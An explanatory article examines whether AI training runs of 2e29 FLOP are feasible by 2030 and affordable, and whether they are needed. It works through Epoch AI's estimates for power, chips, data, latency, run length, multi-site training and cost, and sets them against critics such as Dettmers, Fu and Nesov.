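# Objections to the forecast that AI training will reach 2e29 FLOP by 2030, and arguments that AI progress does not need that scale

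## What does the forecast of 2e29 FLOP by 2030 claim?

The computation used to train the largest AI models has grown about fourfold a year since around 2010. In August 2024, the research group Epoch AI published *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, which examined whether limits on electricity, chips and data, or network delays, would stop that growth before the end of the decade. It concluded that a single training run of 2e29 FLOP would likely be feasible by 2030. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Some critics dispute this figure, but many more dispute the idea, usually presented alongside it, that larger training runs are the main route to more capable AI.

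### Training compute and scaling laws

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. The size of a training run is measured in total FLOP, and the speed of a chip in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The notation 2e25 means a 2 followed by 25 zeros. GPT-4 took around 2e25 FLOP to train, and GPT-2, a much cruder text generator from 2019, took around 2e21. A 2e29 run would therefore use about 10,000 times as many FLOP as GPT-4, which is also about the ratio between GPT-4 and GPT-2.

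Most of that computation has gone into pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict a very large body of text and other data one token at a time. In text, a token is a word or part of a word. After each batch of tokens, the training program adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to reduce the error. Later stages, such as reinforcement learning, reward the model for success at tasks, and their FLOP also count towards training compute. A developer pays for training once per model, but pays for inference, which is running the finished model, every time somebody uses it.

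A standard approximation gives the compute for pretraining:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, released shortly before the forecast, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.6e25 FLOP. A calculation from the hardware gives nearly the same figure. Meta ran 16,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 72 days. Each chip can perform about 1e15 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, so at a utilisation of 40 per cent (the share of peak speed that a run uses) the total is 4e25 FLOP.

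A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, data and training compute. One common form is

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where L is the average error in predicting the next token, E is the error that no model could remove, and researchers fit the other constants to a series of smaller runs. Error falls smoothly as N and D grow, but each further reduction takes a larger multiple of compute than the one before. The best-known version, which DeepMind published in 2022 under the name Chinchilla, implies that a developer with a fixed compute budget should use about 20 tokens per parameter. On that rule a 2e29 run would have some 41 trillion parameters and 820 trillion tokens, roughly 100 times the parameters of Llama 3.1 405B and 55 times its data. The formula covers prediction error only. Which tasks a model can do at a given error is a separate, empirical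 matter, and a good deal of the dispute over scaling turns on it.

### The four ceilings

Epoch AI picked four things that could stop the growth, estimated how much of each a single developer could get by 2030, and calculated the largest training run that supply would allow. The ranges are 80 per cent intervals, and the supply estimates for power and chips assume a run lasts between two and nine months. An H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100 chip.

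| Constraint | Supply by 2030 | Largest run, in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Power, one campus | 1 to 5 GW | 1e28 to 3e29 |
| Power, many linked sites | 2 to 45 GW | 2e28 to 2e30 |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 1e29 to 5e30 |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6e28 to 2e32 |
| Latency | minimum time per training step | 3e30 to 1e32 |

The campus figure is based on sites that companies and utilities were already discussing in 2024. The figure for linked sites is based on the total capacity of US data centres, which was about 40 GW and would reach about 90 GW by 2030 if it grew 15 per cent a year. Ordinary computing would use 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If the best-supplied company has a third of that and uses 80 per cent of its share for training, it could use about 8 GW for one run. The sites would have to exchange updates over optical fibre after every batch, but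 the bandwidth that Epoch AI expects would support runs of 3e29 to 2e31 FLOP, so bandwidth looks like less of an obstacle than electricity.

AI chip production in 2024 was limited by advanced packaging, which joins processors to their memory, and by the supply of high-bandwidth memory. Production of both was growing fast, and the projection is that AI chip output will rise by 30 to 100 per cent a year. On the central estimate, one developer could devote 100 million H100-equivalents to training, enough for 9e29 FLOP.

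The estimated limit from data has the widest range. The indexed web holds about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text, enough for a training run of only about 8e28 FLOP at 20 tokens per parameter. The limit exceeds 2e29 FLOP because the estimate adds images and video, whose value for training a language model was, and still is, hard to measure. The estimate leaves out synthetic data, which is text that AI models generate. Epoch AI thought such data might well remove the limit, but using it would take a lot of compute.

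Latency, the least familiar of the four constraints, limits how many training steps fit in a run of fixed length. A cluster can process the tokens within a batch in parallel, but it has to process the batches one after another, because each starts from the parameters that the previous one adjusted. Within a batch, the data also has to pass through the model's layers in order. Extra chips do not shorten these waits. Larger batches help, but beyond a certain size they add little.

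The tightest of four constraints (power, chips, data and latency) limits the size of a training run. The power range for training across linked sites has a midpoint of 2e29 FLOP on a log scale. The central estimate for chips is 9e29, and the midpoints for data and latency are around 3e30 and 2e31. Epoch AI therefore expected power to be the first limit, followed by chips. But only the latency range lies entirely above 2e29. The power range starts at a tenth of that figure, and the chip and data ranges also start below 2e29. "Likely feasible" therefore describes the middle of a wide distribution, where the margin is modest.

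However, the power figures may understate supply, because they rely on growth forecasts from utilities and analysts and do not allow for a developer building its own plants on a large scale. Epoch AI estimated that in 2030 power for a run would cost about 40 per cent as much as the chips, even if developers had to pay for new gas plants with carbon capture. Money would therefore not prevent extra supply, but delays might, since transmission lines take about ten years to complete and the wait for a grid connection averages five.

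The trend in training compute leads to the same number without any of this. The largest runs in mid-2024 were around 5e25 FLOP, and six years of fourfold growth multiply that by 4,096:

5e25 × 4^6 ≈ 2e29

The ceilings were used to test whether the trend could continue to 2030. The extrapolated figure depends heavily on the growth rate. From the same starting point, threefold growth a year leads to 3.6e28 FLOP by 2030, less than a fifth of the forecast, and fivefold growth leads to 7.8e29 FLOP.

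### The power estimate, step by step

The demand side of the power calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B. An H100 draws 700 watts, and its share of servers, networking and cooling brings that to about 1,700. For 16,000 chips this makes 27 megawatts. A 2e29 run is 5,000 times as large as Llama's, but Epoch AI expected power to grow much less than that:

- AI chips had become 1.28 times as energy-efficient each year since 2010. Six more years of this give a factor of about 4.
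- Training with 8-bit numbers in place of Llama's 16-bit ones roughly doubles the work done per watt, a factor of 2.
- Training runs had been getting 20 per cent longer each year. By 2030 that would make them 3 times as long, and the same work spread over more days needs less power at any moment.

These multiply to 24, and 5,000 divided by 24 is about 200. Two hundred times 27 megawatts is 5.4 GW, or 5.6 GW without the rounding. The report gives this as 6 GW. All US data centres together drew about 20 GW on average at the time, and a very large aluminium smelter draws about 1 GW.

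The third factor is the least certain. It assumes that training runs will lengthen from Llama's 72 days to about 216, but developers have a reason to keep runs shorter, since a model that trains for seven months misses the better methods developed in that time. If run lengths did not grow at all, the same calculation would give 17 GW. *Scaling Intelligence*, a later white paper by Epoch AI and the Electric Power Research Institute, lowered the expected growth in run length to between 10 and 20 per cent a year and estimated that the largest runs of 2030 would need 4 to 16 GW. It forecast demand but did not model in detail whether that much power could be supplied, and Epoch AI called the upper end especially uncertain.

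The cost of the hardware also depends on how long the run lasts. The 2024 report estimates that the hardware for a 2e29 run would cost roughly $200 billion, assuming 30 million H100-equivalents finish it in three months. The 6 GW figure assumes a seven-month run, so the two figures describe different runs. A seven-month run would need less than $100 billion of hardware, and a three-month run would need about 14 GW of power.

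### Feasible, likely, necessary

The 2024 report estimates what the physical supply of inputs permits. Epoch AI did not try to settle whether developers would pay for such a run, so a reader who expects investors to pull back in 2027 can still accept every number in the table above. Epoch AI did think the spending plausible, because the world pays about $60 trillion a year for labour and AI able to replace even part of it would justify trillions of dollars of investment.

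In September 2025 Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* went further. Google DeepMind, which trains models of this kind itself, commissioned the work, though the authors say that the views are their own. Here the continuation of scaling is a prediction. Training compute would keep growing four- to fivefold a year and reach about 1e29 FLOP by 2030, on clusters costing around $200 billion. The largest runs would draw about 10 GW. (In February 2025 xAI's Grok-3 had become the first model that Epoch AI estimated at more than 1e26 FLOP.)

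Epoch AI's argument for "likely" is based mostly on extrapolation. The trend had lasted since 2010, and someone who extended it in 2020 would have predicted the largest run of 2024 fairly well. Epoch AI looked for a compelling reason to expect a break before 2030 and found none. Revenue at the leading developers was growing two- to threefold a year, which would bring it to hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030, and spending plans already covered the clusters expected up to 2028. The prediction still depends on investment continuing to grow, which Epoch AI calls a key uncertainty.

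That is a reasonable default, but two growth rates in the 2025 report cast some doubt on it. The world's installed stock of leading AI chips grows about 2.3-fold a year, while the largest training runs grow four- to fivefold. Epoch AI explains that the runs can outgrow the stock because the largest use only about 2.5 per cent of it. If run lengths stay flat, five years of fourfold growth would raise that share to about 40 per cent, well above the 26 per cent that the 2024 report took as its best guess for one developer. At fivefold growth, the largest run would need more chips than exist. A developer can ease this limit somewhat by acquiring a larger share of the stock, and in 2026 Epoch AI judged that OpenAI and Anthropic were adding computing capacity faster than the industry as a whole and would probably continue to do so.

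Neither report names an ability that would first appear at 2e29 FLOP. They forecast that a run of that size is feasible, and even likely, but they claim less about whether it is necessary than their critics often assume. The 2024 report says that another advance as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 is possible. The 2025 report calls compute the key to AI progress and says better algorithms matter mainly because they let developers use more of it. But Epoch AI also says that it has little certainty about how much compute an AI would need to perform any cognitive task that a human can.

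### Four kinds of objection

Epoch AI's *What will AI look like in 2030?*, a short companion to the 2025 report, lists six arguments for a slowdown: scaling stops improving models, data runs out, power runs short, costs become too high, developers turn to more efficient algorithms, or they move their chips from training to inference. These and most other objections come down to four claims, which conflict with different parts of the forecast.

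Some critics hold that nobody can carry out a 2e29 FLOP training run by 2030 because of shortages of power, chips or usable data. This is the only claim that directly contradicts the 2024 report. To establish it, critics must show that at least one of the report's ceilings on training compute is really below 2e29 FLOP. For instance, they could show that no developer will have 6 GW available for a seven-month run, or the 16 million H100-equivalents needed to finish in six months.

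Others accept that the training run is possible but deny that anyone will pay for it. Investors may lose patience, or developers may find that they earn more by using their chips to serve customers than to train the next model. These objections dispute the 2025 prediction but not the feasibility estimate.

People who argue that such a run would return too little usually say that scaling is "hitting a wall". According to the newsletter Transformer, headlines in the autumn of 2024 declared scaling dead after reports that companies were getting too little from larger pretraining runs, and the disappointing reception of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 the following February seemed to confirm it. The phrase can mean that prediction error has stopped following the scaling law, though Epoch AI found little public evidence of that. It can also mean that error keeps falling as the law predicts, but the model improves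 less than people hoped at the work they want from it. Epoch AI answered that GPT-4.5 had gained about as much over GPT-4o on benchmarks as its extra compute would suggest. On a set of hard science questions, the gain was about 20 per cent, compared with a recent average of 14 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. Customers and investors may still decide that such a gain is not worth the price, and if investors do, weak returns become a reason not to fund the run.

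The remaining claim is that AI progress does not need a 2e29 FLOP training run, because capability will come from better algorithms, reinforcement learning, longer reasoning at the time of use, or some other way of learning. This claim conflicts with the two main reports only over the central role they give to compute. One reader's whole reply to the 2024 report was that so much scaling and electricity would not be needed, with a link to a forecast that Nathan Helm-Burger had posted that August. Answering a question from nonzerosum (2024), in *What do you expect AI capabilities may look like in 2028?*, Helm-Burger expected AI that improves itself by mid-2026 and artificial general intelligence by late 2027. On that schedule, general intelligence would arrive about three years before anyone could finish a 2e29 FLOP run. In Roger Dearnaley's reply to the same question, reaching something close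 to general intelligence by 2028 depended on five conditions, including that investors keep raising their spending and that data and power do not run out. Dearnaley thought that if any one condition failed, progress would slow but not stall.

Neither forecaster in that exchange disputes a number in the report, and few other critics do. Most attack the wider thesis that scale drives progress, often by combining several claims. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028*, for example, predicts that training compute will grow more slowly towards the end of the decade and that natural text will run short. It also expresses doubt that reinforcement learning will fill the gap. If that kind of training mostly brings out abilities that a model already acquired in pretraining, the pretrained model limits what it can add. Slower growth would make a 2e29 run by 2030 less likely, while the doubt about reinforcement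 learning concerns how useful such a run would be and could prove correct even if the run takes place on time.

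## Can the chips, power and networks for such a run be built by 2030?

A run of 2e29 FLOP that lasts nine months needs about 11 million H100-equivalents. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), an H100 has a peak speed of 2e15 FLOP/s with 8-bit numbers, twice its 16-bit speed. At a utilisation of 40 per cent each chip does 8e14 FLOP/s, and nine months last about 2.37e7 seconds:

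2e29 / (8e14 × 2.37e7) ≈ 1.1e7

A nine-month run, the longest that Epoch AI's 2024 forecast allowed for, would need 11 million chips, and a shorter run would need more. Eleven million is still well below 20 million, Epoch AI's low estimate of what one developer could devote to training in 2030.

No single site is yet close to large enough for a 2e29 FLOP training run. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, lists SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis as the largest known AI data centre, with 1.5 million H100-equivalents. Nine months of training there would yield about 2.8e28 FLOP, a seventh of the target. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, which would yield 7e28 FLOP in the same time, about a third of the target.

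The largest site would have to grow at roughly the rate implied by Hyperion's schedule, which is a little over twofold a year. To finish by the end of 2030, a nine-month run has to start by April of that year, which requires the largest site to grow about 1.8-fold a year from its present size. If the run has to be complete when 2030 begins, the required rate is 2.3-fold a year, slightly faster than Hyperion's. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so the absence of an 11-million-chip site from today's plans is weak evidence that nobody will have one in 2030.

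Nearly every AI chip needs advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory, the two inputs that held back production in 2024, so chip sales give a rough indication of how much shortages have limited production. Epoch AI finds that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Part of that growth comes from faster chips. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, found that 16-bit speed doubles every 1.43 years, which is growth of 62 per cent a year. If the average chip sold improved at that rate, the number of chips sold grew by about 54 per cent a year, within the range of 30 to 100 per cent that Epoch AI projected in 2024. This rough calculation suggests that shortages have not pushed output below the projection, though they may have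 raised prices and delayed orders.

### Have AI chips stopped improving?

Tim Dettmers, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI known for his methods for low-precision arithmetic, thinks that hardware progress is nearly over. His December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* starts from the physics of moving data. A processor can work only on data that has reached it. Smaller transistors keep making arithmetic more efficient, but the resources needed to move data rise with the square of the distance, and larger memories have to be further away. Dettmers gives the example of the cache, the memory on the chip itself. Its three levels use the same technology, but the larger ones are slower because they are further from the circuits that calculate. He argues that a manufacturer could easily build a chip with a peak of 1e19 FLOP/s, but that no memory could supply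 it with data fast enough.

Dettmers argues that GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100, reached their best performance per dollar around 2018. Since then, he says, manufacturers have relied on features they can add only once: 16-bit numbers, Tensor Cores (circuits that multiply small matrices), high-bandwidth memory, a unit that speeds up transfers within the chip, 8-bit numbers and finally 4-bit numbers. He believes his own research has already identified the best low-precision formats, so any further change would trade memory use against speed. Better design of whole racks can still help, but he expects those gains to run out in 2026 or 2027.

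Dettmers accepts that scaling laws hold, but he argues that steady improvement requires exponentially more computation and that falling computing prices used to cancel this out. Without those falling prices, spending has to grow exponentially too, which in his view left "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" from the end of 2025.

The date of 2018 does not fit the price data. Epoch AI calculates that since 2023 the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49 per cent more performance each year, after inflation. But performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation. Blackwell also added hardware support for 4-bit numbers, so Dettmers could attribute the jump to another feature that cannot be repeated.

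Epoch AI does not split its figure of 49 per cent a year between lower precision and other gains. The study of Nvidia's chips by Del Sozzo and colleagues allows a rough check because it holds precision fixed. Launch prices doubled about every five years, while 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years. Together, these trends imply that 16-bit speed per dollar doubled every two years, or grew 41 per cent a year. The two trends may not cover exactly the same chips, and the study covers a much longer period than Epoch AI's figure. Still, growth of 41 per cent at fixed precision suggests that lower precision accounts for a minor part of Epoch AI's 49 per cent. Counting each new chip at its lowest precision, as Nvidia's "Huang's law" does, gives nearly twice the rate of progress that Del Sozzo and colleagues find.

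The list of one-off features also has a timing problem. Half of it predates the supposed peak, since Nvidia's data-centre chips got 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016 and Tensor Cores in 2017. Later generations enlarged the Tensor Cores, and Blackwell joined two pieces of silicon in one package. Dettmers might fairly answer that these changes simply add more silicon, but then they should not have improved performance per dollar.

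The objection about memory is stronger. The bandwidth of a GPU's main memory has doubled only every 3.3 to 3.4 years, while 16-bit speed grows about fivefold in the same time. A chip can work on something else while it waits for data, but this does nothing for limited bandwidth, as Hennessy (2026) points out in *Computational Challenges on the Road to AGI*. The idea that chip progress will end also has support from Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*. Its model, based on 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, predicts that progress will stop between 2027 and 2035, when transistors can shrink no further.

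Even if Dettmers is right and chips stop improving now, developers could still reach 2e29 FLOP with existing chips. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* describes a 10 GW cluster of about 3.7 million Blackwell GPUs, equivalent to 10 million H100s, with a combined peak of 2e22 FLOP/s. At 40 per cent utilisation, it would complete 1.9e29 FLOP in nine months. A halt in chip progress would require more power and money than Epoch AI assumed in 2024, when it put the power needed at 6 GW. But the extra money is less than Dettmers's argument implies, because costs were already growing exponentially. Epoch AI estimates that training costs rise 3.5-fold a year while training compute rises fivefold, so spending has contributed far more of the growth than better chips have. If chips stopped improving, costs would have to rise fivefold a year to sustain the trend.

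### How much of the hardware goes unused?

Dan Fu, who leads the work on kernels (the low-level programs that run on GPUs) at the cloud company Together AI, answered Dettmers the same month. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) summarises his argument that training runs such as those of DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 4 often achieve only about 20 per cent utilisation, and inference is often in single digits. He argues that better software and 4-bit training could recover much of the unused capacity. Fu adds that today's models lag behind what current hardware allows because developers trained them on older chips, and that the effect of clusters of more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs had yet to show in the models.

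The 20 per cent figure depends on which peak speed it is measured against. Baobao Algorithm Notes, in *How Efficient Is DeepSeek V3?*, calculates about 37 per cent for the same model. The two estimates are probably compatible, because DeepSeek did much of the training with 8-bit numbers, and 37 per cent of a chip's 16-bit peak is 18.5 per cent of its 8-bit peak.

This is a problem for the forecast because the requirement of 11 million H100-equivalents assumes that chips run at 40 per cent of their peak 8-bit speed, about twice what DeepSeek-V3 achieved. At 20 per cent, the same run would need 21 million. The table shows what a nine-month 8-bit run would yield at each level of utilisation.

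| Cluster | H100-equivalents | FLOP at 40% | FLOP at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, November 2026 | 1.5 million | 2.8e28 | 1.4e28 |
| Hyperion, expected January 2028 | 3.7 million | 7.0e28 | 3.5e28 |
| Epoch AI's 10 GW design | 10 million | 1.9e29 | 9.5e28 |

The unused capacity that Fu describes is real, but the requirement of 11 million H100-equivalents already assumes that about a quarter of it will be used, by raising utilization from 20 to 40 per cent. Training with 4-bit numbers would add more capacity, because it doubles peak speed again on chips that support it.

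In their January 2026 debate on The MAD Podcast, *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), Dettmers again argued from memory movement and Fu from utilisation. Their positions overlap more than their essay titles suggest, because chips stand idle partly while waiting for data. The amount of idle time that better software can recover depends on how much of the waiting is caused by the hardware's limited bandwidth.

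### How long a run can last

A developer can also get more FLOP from the same chips by training for longer, and this has been an important source of past growth. Epoch AI found that training time grew about 1.4-fold a year across 38 large language models released since 2020. Training time cannot keep growing at this rate for much longer, because a run mostly uses the methods and chips available when it starts.

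The trade-off has a simple form. Suppose a developer wants the best possible model on a fixed date and starts training T years before it. The amount of computation is proportional to T, but the methods and hardware are T years out of date when the model appears. If the two together improve at a continuous rate r, the developer should choose T to maximise

T × e^(−rT)

The best run length is T = 1/r. Epoch AI's median estimates are that algorithms improve threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves 1.35-fold, so r = ln 3 + ln 1.35 ≈ 1.4 and T is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. A developer planning a longer run would do better to start later with improved methods. Epoch AI's 90 per cent interval for this limit is 6.1 to 14.2 months. On the current trend, frontier runs will reach it around May 2027, with an interval of August 2025 to September 2029.

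Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs. The share is smaller at the rates measured since 2020. Run length has grown 1.4-fold a year and training compute fivefold, so longer runs account for only about a fifth of the growth on a log scale. If run length stops growing and nothing else makes up the difference, compute will grow 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold. After three years, runs would be little more than a third of the size the trend predicts. Developers could compensate by adding chips faster or linking more clusters, but both would draw on supplies of chips and power that are already strained.

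Faster progress in algorithms would increase the number of chips needed. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, the top of Epoch AI's range, the best length for a training run drops below six months, and 2e29 FLOP would then need about 17 million H100-equivalents.

### Moving data within and between chips

Adding chips to a training run helps only while they can be kept busy. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, estimates that with 2024 hardware and methods, the limit for a three-month run is about 2e28 FLOP, a tenth of the forecast. Beyond that, moving data takes longer than the arithmetic.

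The cause is that training compute grows faster than the arithmetic in a single batch. Under the Chinchilla rule, training compute rises with the square of the number of parameters, while the arithmetic per batch rises roughly in proportion to the parameters. To finish a larger run in the same three months, a developer has to divide each batch among many more chips, so each chip multiplies smaller matrices. Multiplying two d × d matrices takes about 2d³ operations and 3d² memory reads and writes, so halving d cuts the arithmetic by a factor of eight but the memory traffic by only a factor of four. If the matrices become small enough, the chip spends most of its time moving data to and from memory.

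Traffic between chips grows too, and how much depends on how the developer divides the work:

- In data parallelism, each chip or group of chips processes a different part of the batch, and they exchange results once per training step.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each chip different layers of the model, and data passes from one to the next.
- Tensor parallelism splits individual matrix multiplications, so the chips have to synchronise after every one or two of them.

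Developers combine data, pipeline and tensor parallelism to reduce traffic between GPUs. The Falcon-180B training run, for example, used 64-way data, 8-way pipeline and 8-way tensor parallelism on 4,096 GPUs. Faster chips do not necessarily raise the limit. The H100 has a lower limit than its predecessor, the A100, because its arithmetic speed improved more than its bandwidth. This comparison is the evidence in Epoch AI's own work that most strongly supports Dettmers.

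However, efficiency only starts to fall at 2e28 FLOP, and a developer willing to accept lower utilisation can go further. In the analysis, latency imposes an absolute limit at about 2e31 FLOP. The 2e28 figure also assumes a three-month run. The same cluster could run for nine months and complete 6e28 FLOP without any loss of utilisation.

The size of the batch matters most. Larger batches mean fewer steps and more work for each chip between exchanges, but they help only up to a certain point, the critical batch size. Epoch AI's main estimate has batch size growing with the cube root of the number of parameters. Days before the analysis appeared, Zhang and colleagues published measurements that suggested faster growth:

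B = 17.75 × D^0.47

Here B is the critical batch size and D the training data, both in tokens. Under this rule, utilisation starts to fall at around 3e30 FLOP, fifteen times the forecast. A 2e29 FLOP run on 820 trillion tokens would use batches of about 180 million tokens. DeepSeek-V3's largest batches had 63 million, so the rule has to hold somewhat beyond known practice, at about three times that size.

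Larger groups of closely linked chips also help. Tensor parallelism needs such frequent exchanges that developers confine it to chips joined by Nvidia's fast NVLink connections. NVLink joins eight GPUs in a standard H100 server and 72 in a Blackwell rack, so developers can split each multiplication more finely before any traffic has to leave the rack. Epoch AI doubted that hardware alone could raise the limit even tenfold, because memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency would all have to improve together. It thought larger batches were more promising.

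Much of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating attempts at tasks, which chips can do separately. But *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* notes that slow generation on older hardware reduces the number of training steps that fit into a few months, so a developer with plenty of chips could still complete too few steps.

### Power at one site

At the efficiency of the Blackwell cluster described above, 11 million H100-equivalents would draw between 10 and 11 GW. The newest sites may be more efficient. Epoch AI puts the largest data centres of November 2026 at nearly a gigawatt each. If Colossus 2 draws that much, the same number of H100-equivalents at its efficiency would draw about 7 GW.

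Utilities would struggle to deliver either amount to one place. John Ketchum, who heads NextEra, the largest US utility, said that some sites could readily take 1 GW but that finding one for 5 GW would "take some work". Epoch AI reports in its study of decentralised training that grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests above 200 MW. At that pace, a developer who applied in December 2026 would get an answer in mid-2031. A run that starts in spring 2030 therefore needs either a grid connection requested by autumn 2025 or power generated at the site.

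Meta and xAI have both used on-site generation for the first stages of large data centres, at a scale of hundreds of megawatts. At the time of Epoch AI's study, when Grok 4 was the largest training run, Epoch knew of no planned AI data centre with more than 1 GW of off-grid power. Exceeding that would take major infrastructure such as a large gas pipeline. Transmission also limits supply from the grid, since even the highest-capacity US corridors carry only 6 to 7 GW over long distances. The data-centre company Crusoe says it has designed a 1.8 GW site in Wyoming to grow to 10 GW, which would be large enough for the run. On this evidence, though, it would be unwise to count on a campus of that size by spring 2030.

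### Spreading the run over many sites

Smaller sites are easier to supply with power. Norris and colleagues, whom Epoch AI cites, estimated that the US grid could serve 76 GW of new data centres from existing spare capacity if the data centres agreed to cut their consumption for 22 hours a year. The remaining question is whether developers can train one model across distant sites.

Epoch AI described an example cluster spread across 23 sites in the eastern US, connected by a 4,800 km ring of optical fibre. Each site is near a gas power plant with 300 to 800 MW to spare. The plants stand in for power available in each area, and Epoch AI does not expect these particular plants to be available. The cluster draws 10 GW and completes 5e28 FLOP in about 100 days at 30 per cent utilisation. Over nine months it would reach 1.4e29 FLOP. It trains a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of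 its parameters for each token. The model has 72 trillion parameters, with 4 trillion active at a time.

Every site holds a copy of the model and processes its share of each batch. The sites then exchange their proposed adjustments and update their copies. Training on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes 1.8 million steps, which leaves 4.8 seconds for each. Epoch AI wanted the exchange to take no more than about 5 per cent of that, or 250 milliseconds.

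A signal takes 24 milliseconds to travel the length of the fibre. Sending adjustments for 72 trillion parameters takes far longer, even at 6 petabits (6e15 bits) per second, 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Together they take about 220 milliseconds. At worst, if no computing happens during each exchange, a 100-day run lasts five days longer. The fibre and switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of building the data centres.

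The weak point of the example is its batch of 1.1 billion tokens, which Epoch AI extrapolated from published experiments. That is 17 times DeepSeek-V3's largest batch, and the rule from Zhang and colleagues gives only about 280 million tokens for the same data. If the batch could not exceed DeepSeek-V3's 63 million tokens, each step would have to finish in about 0.27 seconds, and an exchange of 0.22 seconds would take nearly as long as the computing. More fibre would shorten the exchange, and developers could afford much more of it because the network is a small part of the cost. A smaller critical batch would therefore make the scheme less efficient but would not rule it out.

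Developers have limited experience of splitting a training run across sites. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 km apart. When Epoch AI wrote, nobody had trained a model across anything like 23 sites, and the additional links would cause more failures and require permits from many jurisdictions. Epoch AI expects developers to prefer large campuses while they can get the power, and to link sites of up to a few gigawatts each once they need more than about 10 GW. A 2e29 FLOP run would not need to be as scattered as the 23-site example, since three sites with Hyperion's planned capacity would together hold 11 million H100-equivalents.

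## Will developers spend the money and computing capacity on one training run?

Even if suppliers can deliver 11 million H100-equivalents and the electricity to run them, a developer still has to pay for them and use them to train one model for months while customers want the same chips. Most doubts about the money are based on how fast spending has to grow. Vladimir Nesov quantified this argument in *Slowdown After 2028* (2025).

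### Nesov's funding argument

Nesov compares the computing systems used for successive frontier models. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 on about 24,000 Nvidia A100 chips, with a combined 16-bit peak of 7.2e18 FLOP/s. The site that Crusoe was building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, was due to hold 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, with a peak of about 1.1e21 FLOP/s. Peak performance would therefore grow roughly 160-fold in four years, or 3.55-fold a year.

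About two-thirds of that growth, on a log scale, came from higher spending. A system of 100,000 H100s cost $4 to 5 billion in 2024, including buildings and networks. Nesov puts the Abilene system at $22 to 28 billion, so costs rose about 2.35-fold a year. If that trend continues, a leading training system will cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. He calls the 2028 figure borderline plausible, and doubts anyone will pay the 2030 figure unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then.

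If spending stops rising, the size of a new system can grow only as fast as hardware gets cheaper, about 1.4-fold a year. Because growth compounds, the slowdown is larger than the two rates suggest:

ln 3.55 / ln 1.4 ≈ 3.8

Nesov calculates that training systems will grow about 2,000-fold between 2022 and 2028, but that the next 2,000-fold increase would take until 2050, nearly four times as long.

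Nesov's calculation treats each training system as a separate purchase. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that the total stock of chips keeps growing for years even when annual spending is flat, because new chips add to the old ones. A developer willing to combine several generations of hardware would therefore slow down less abruptly than Nesov's figures imply.

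### What a 2e29 run would cost

The $770 billion system is several times larger than the forecast requires. To complete 2e29 FLOP in four months (1.05e7 seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation, a system needs a peak speed of

2e29 / (0.4 × 1.05e7) ≈ 4.8e22 FLOP/s

A rack of Rubin Ultra, the Nvidia generation planned for 2027, should provide about 1.6e18 FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and cost about $12 million, including its share of the site. The run would need 30,000 racks, which would cost about $360 billion.

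Finishing in four months and using 16-bit numbers both raise the cost, though. The same run would cost about $80 billion if it used 8-bit numbers at twice the speed and took nine months. Nesov's prices lead to a similar figure. His 2028 system has a peak of 1.5e22 FLOP/s and costs $140 billion, and at that price 11 million H100-equivalents would cost about $100 billion. The run is therefore affordable even if spending on a single system never exceeds the level Nesov considers borderline plausible.

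Both figures rely on hardware getting cheaper. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre in 2026 at $38 billion. At the efficiency of recent sites, 11 million H100-equivalents would draw 7 to 11 GW.

| Prices used | Length of run | Number format | Cost of the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's 2024 projection for 2030 | 3 months | 8-bit | $200 billion |
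| Rubin Ultra racks, 2027 | 4 months | 16-bit | $360 billion |
| Rubin Ultra racks, 2027 | 9 months | 8-bit | $80 billion |
| Nesov's trend, 2028 | 9 months | 8-bit | $100 billion |
| Data centres of 2026 | 9 months | 8-bit | $270 to 420 billion |

These prices are for equipment that its owner can also use before and after the run. If the system lasts five years, a nine-month run uses up 15 per cent of its life. That share of the purchase price is $12 to 15 billion at the prices expected for 2027 and 2028, or $40 to 63 billion at 2026 prices. Electricity and other running costs add a few billion dollars. Investors have to provide the full purchase price, but the developer gives up only the cost of the run by training this model instead of doing something else.

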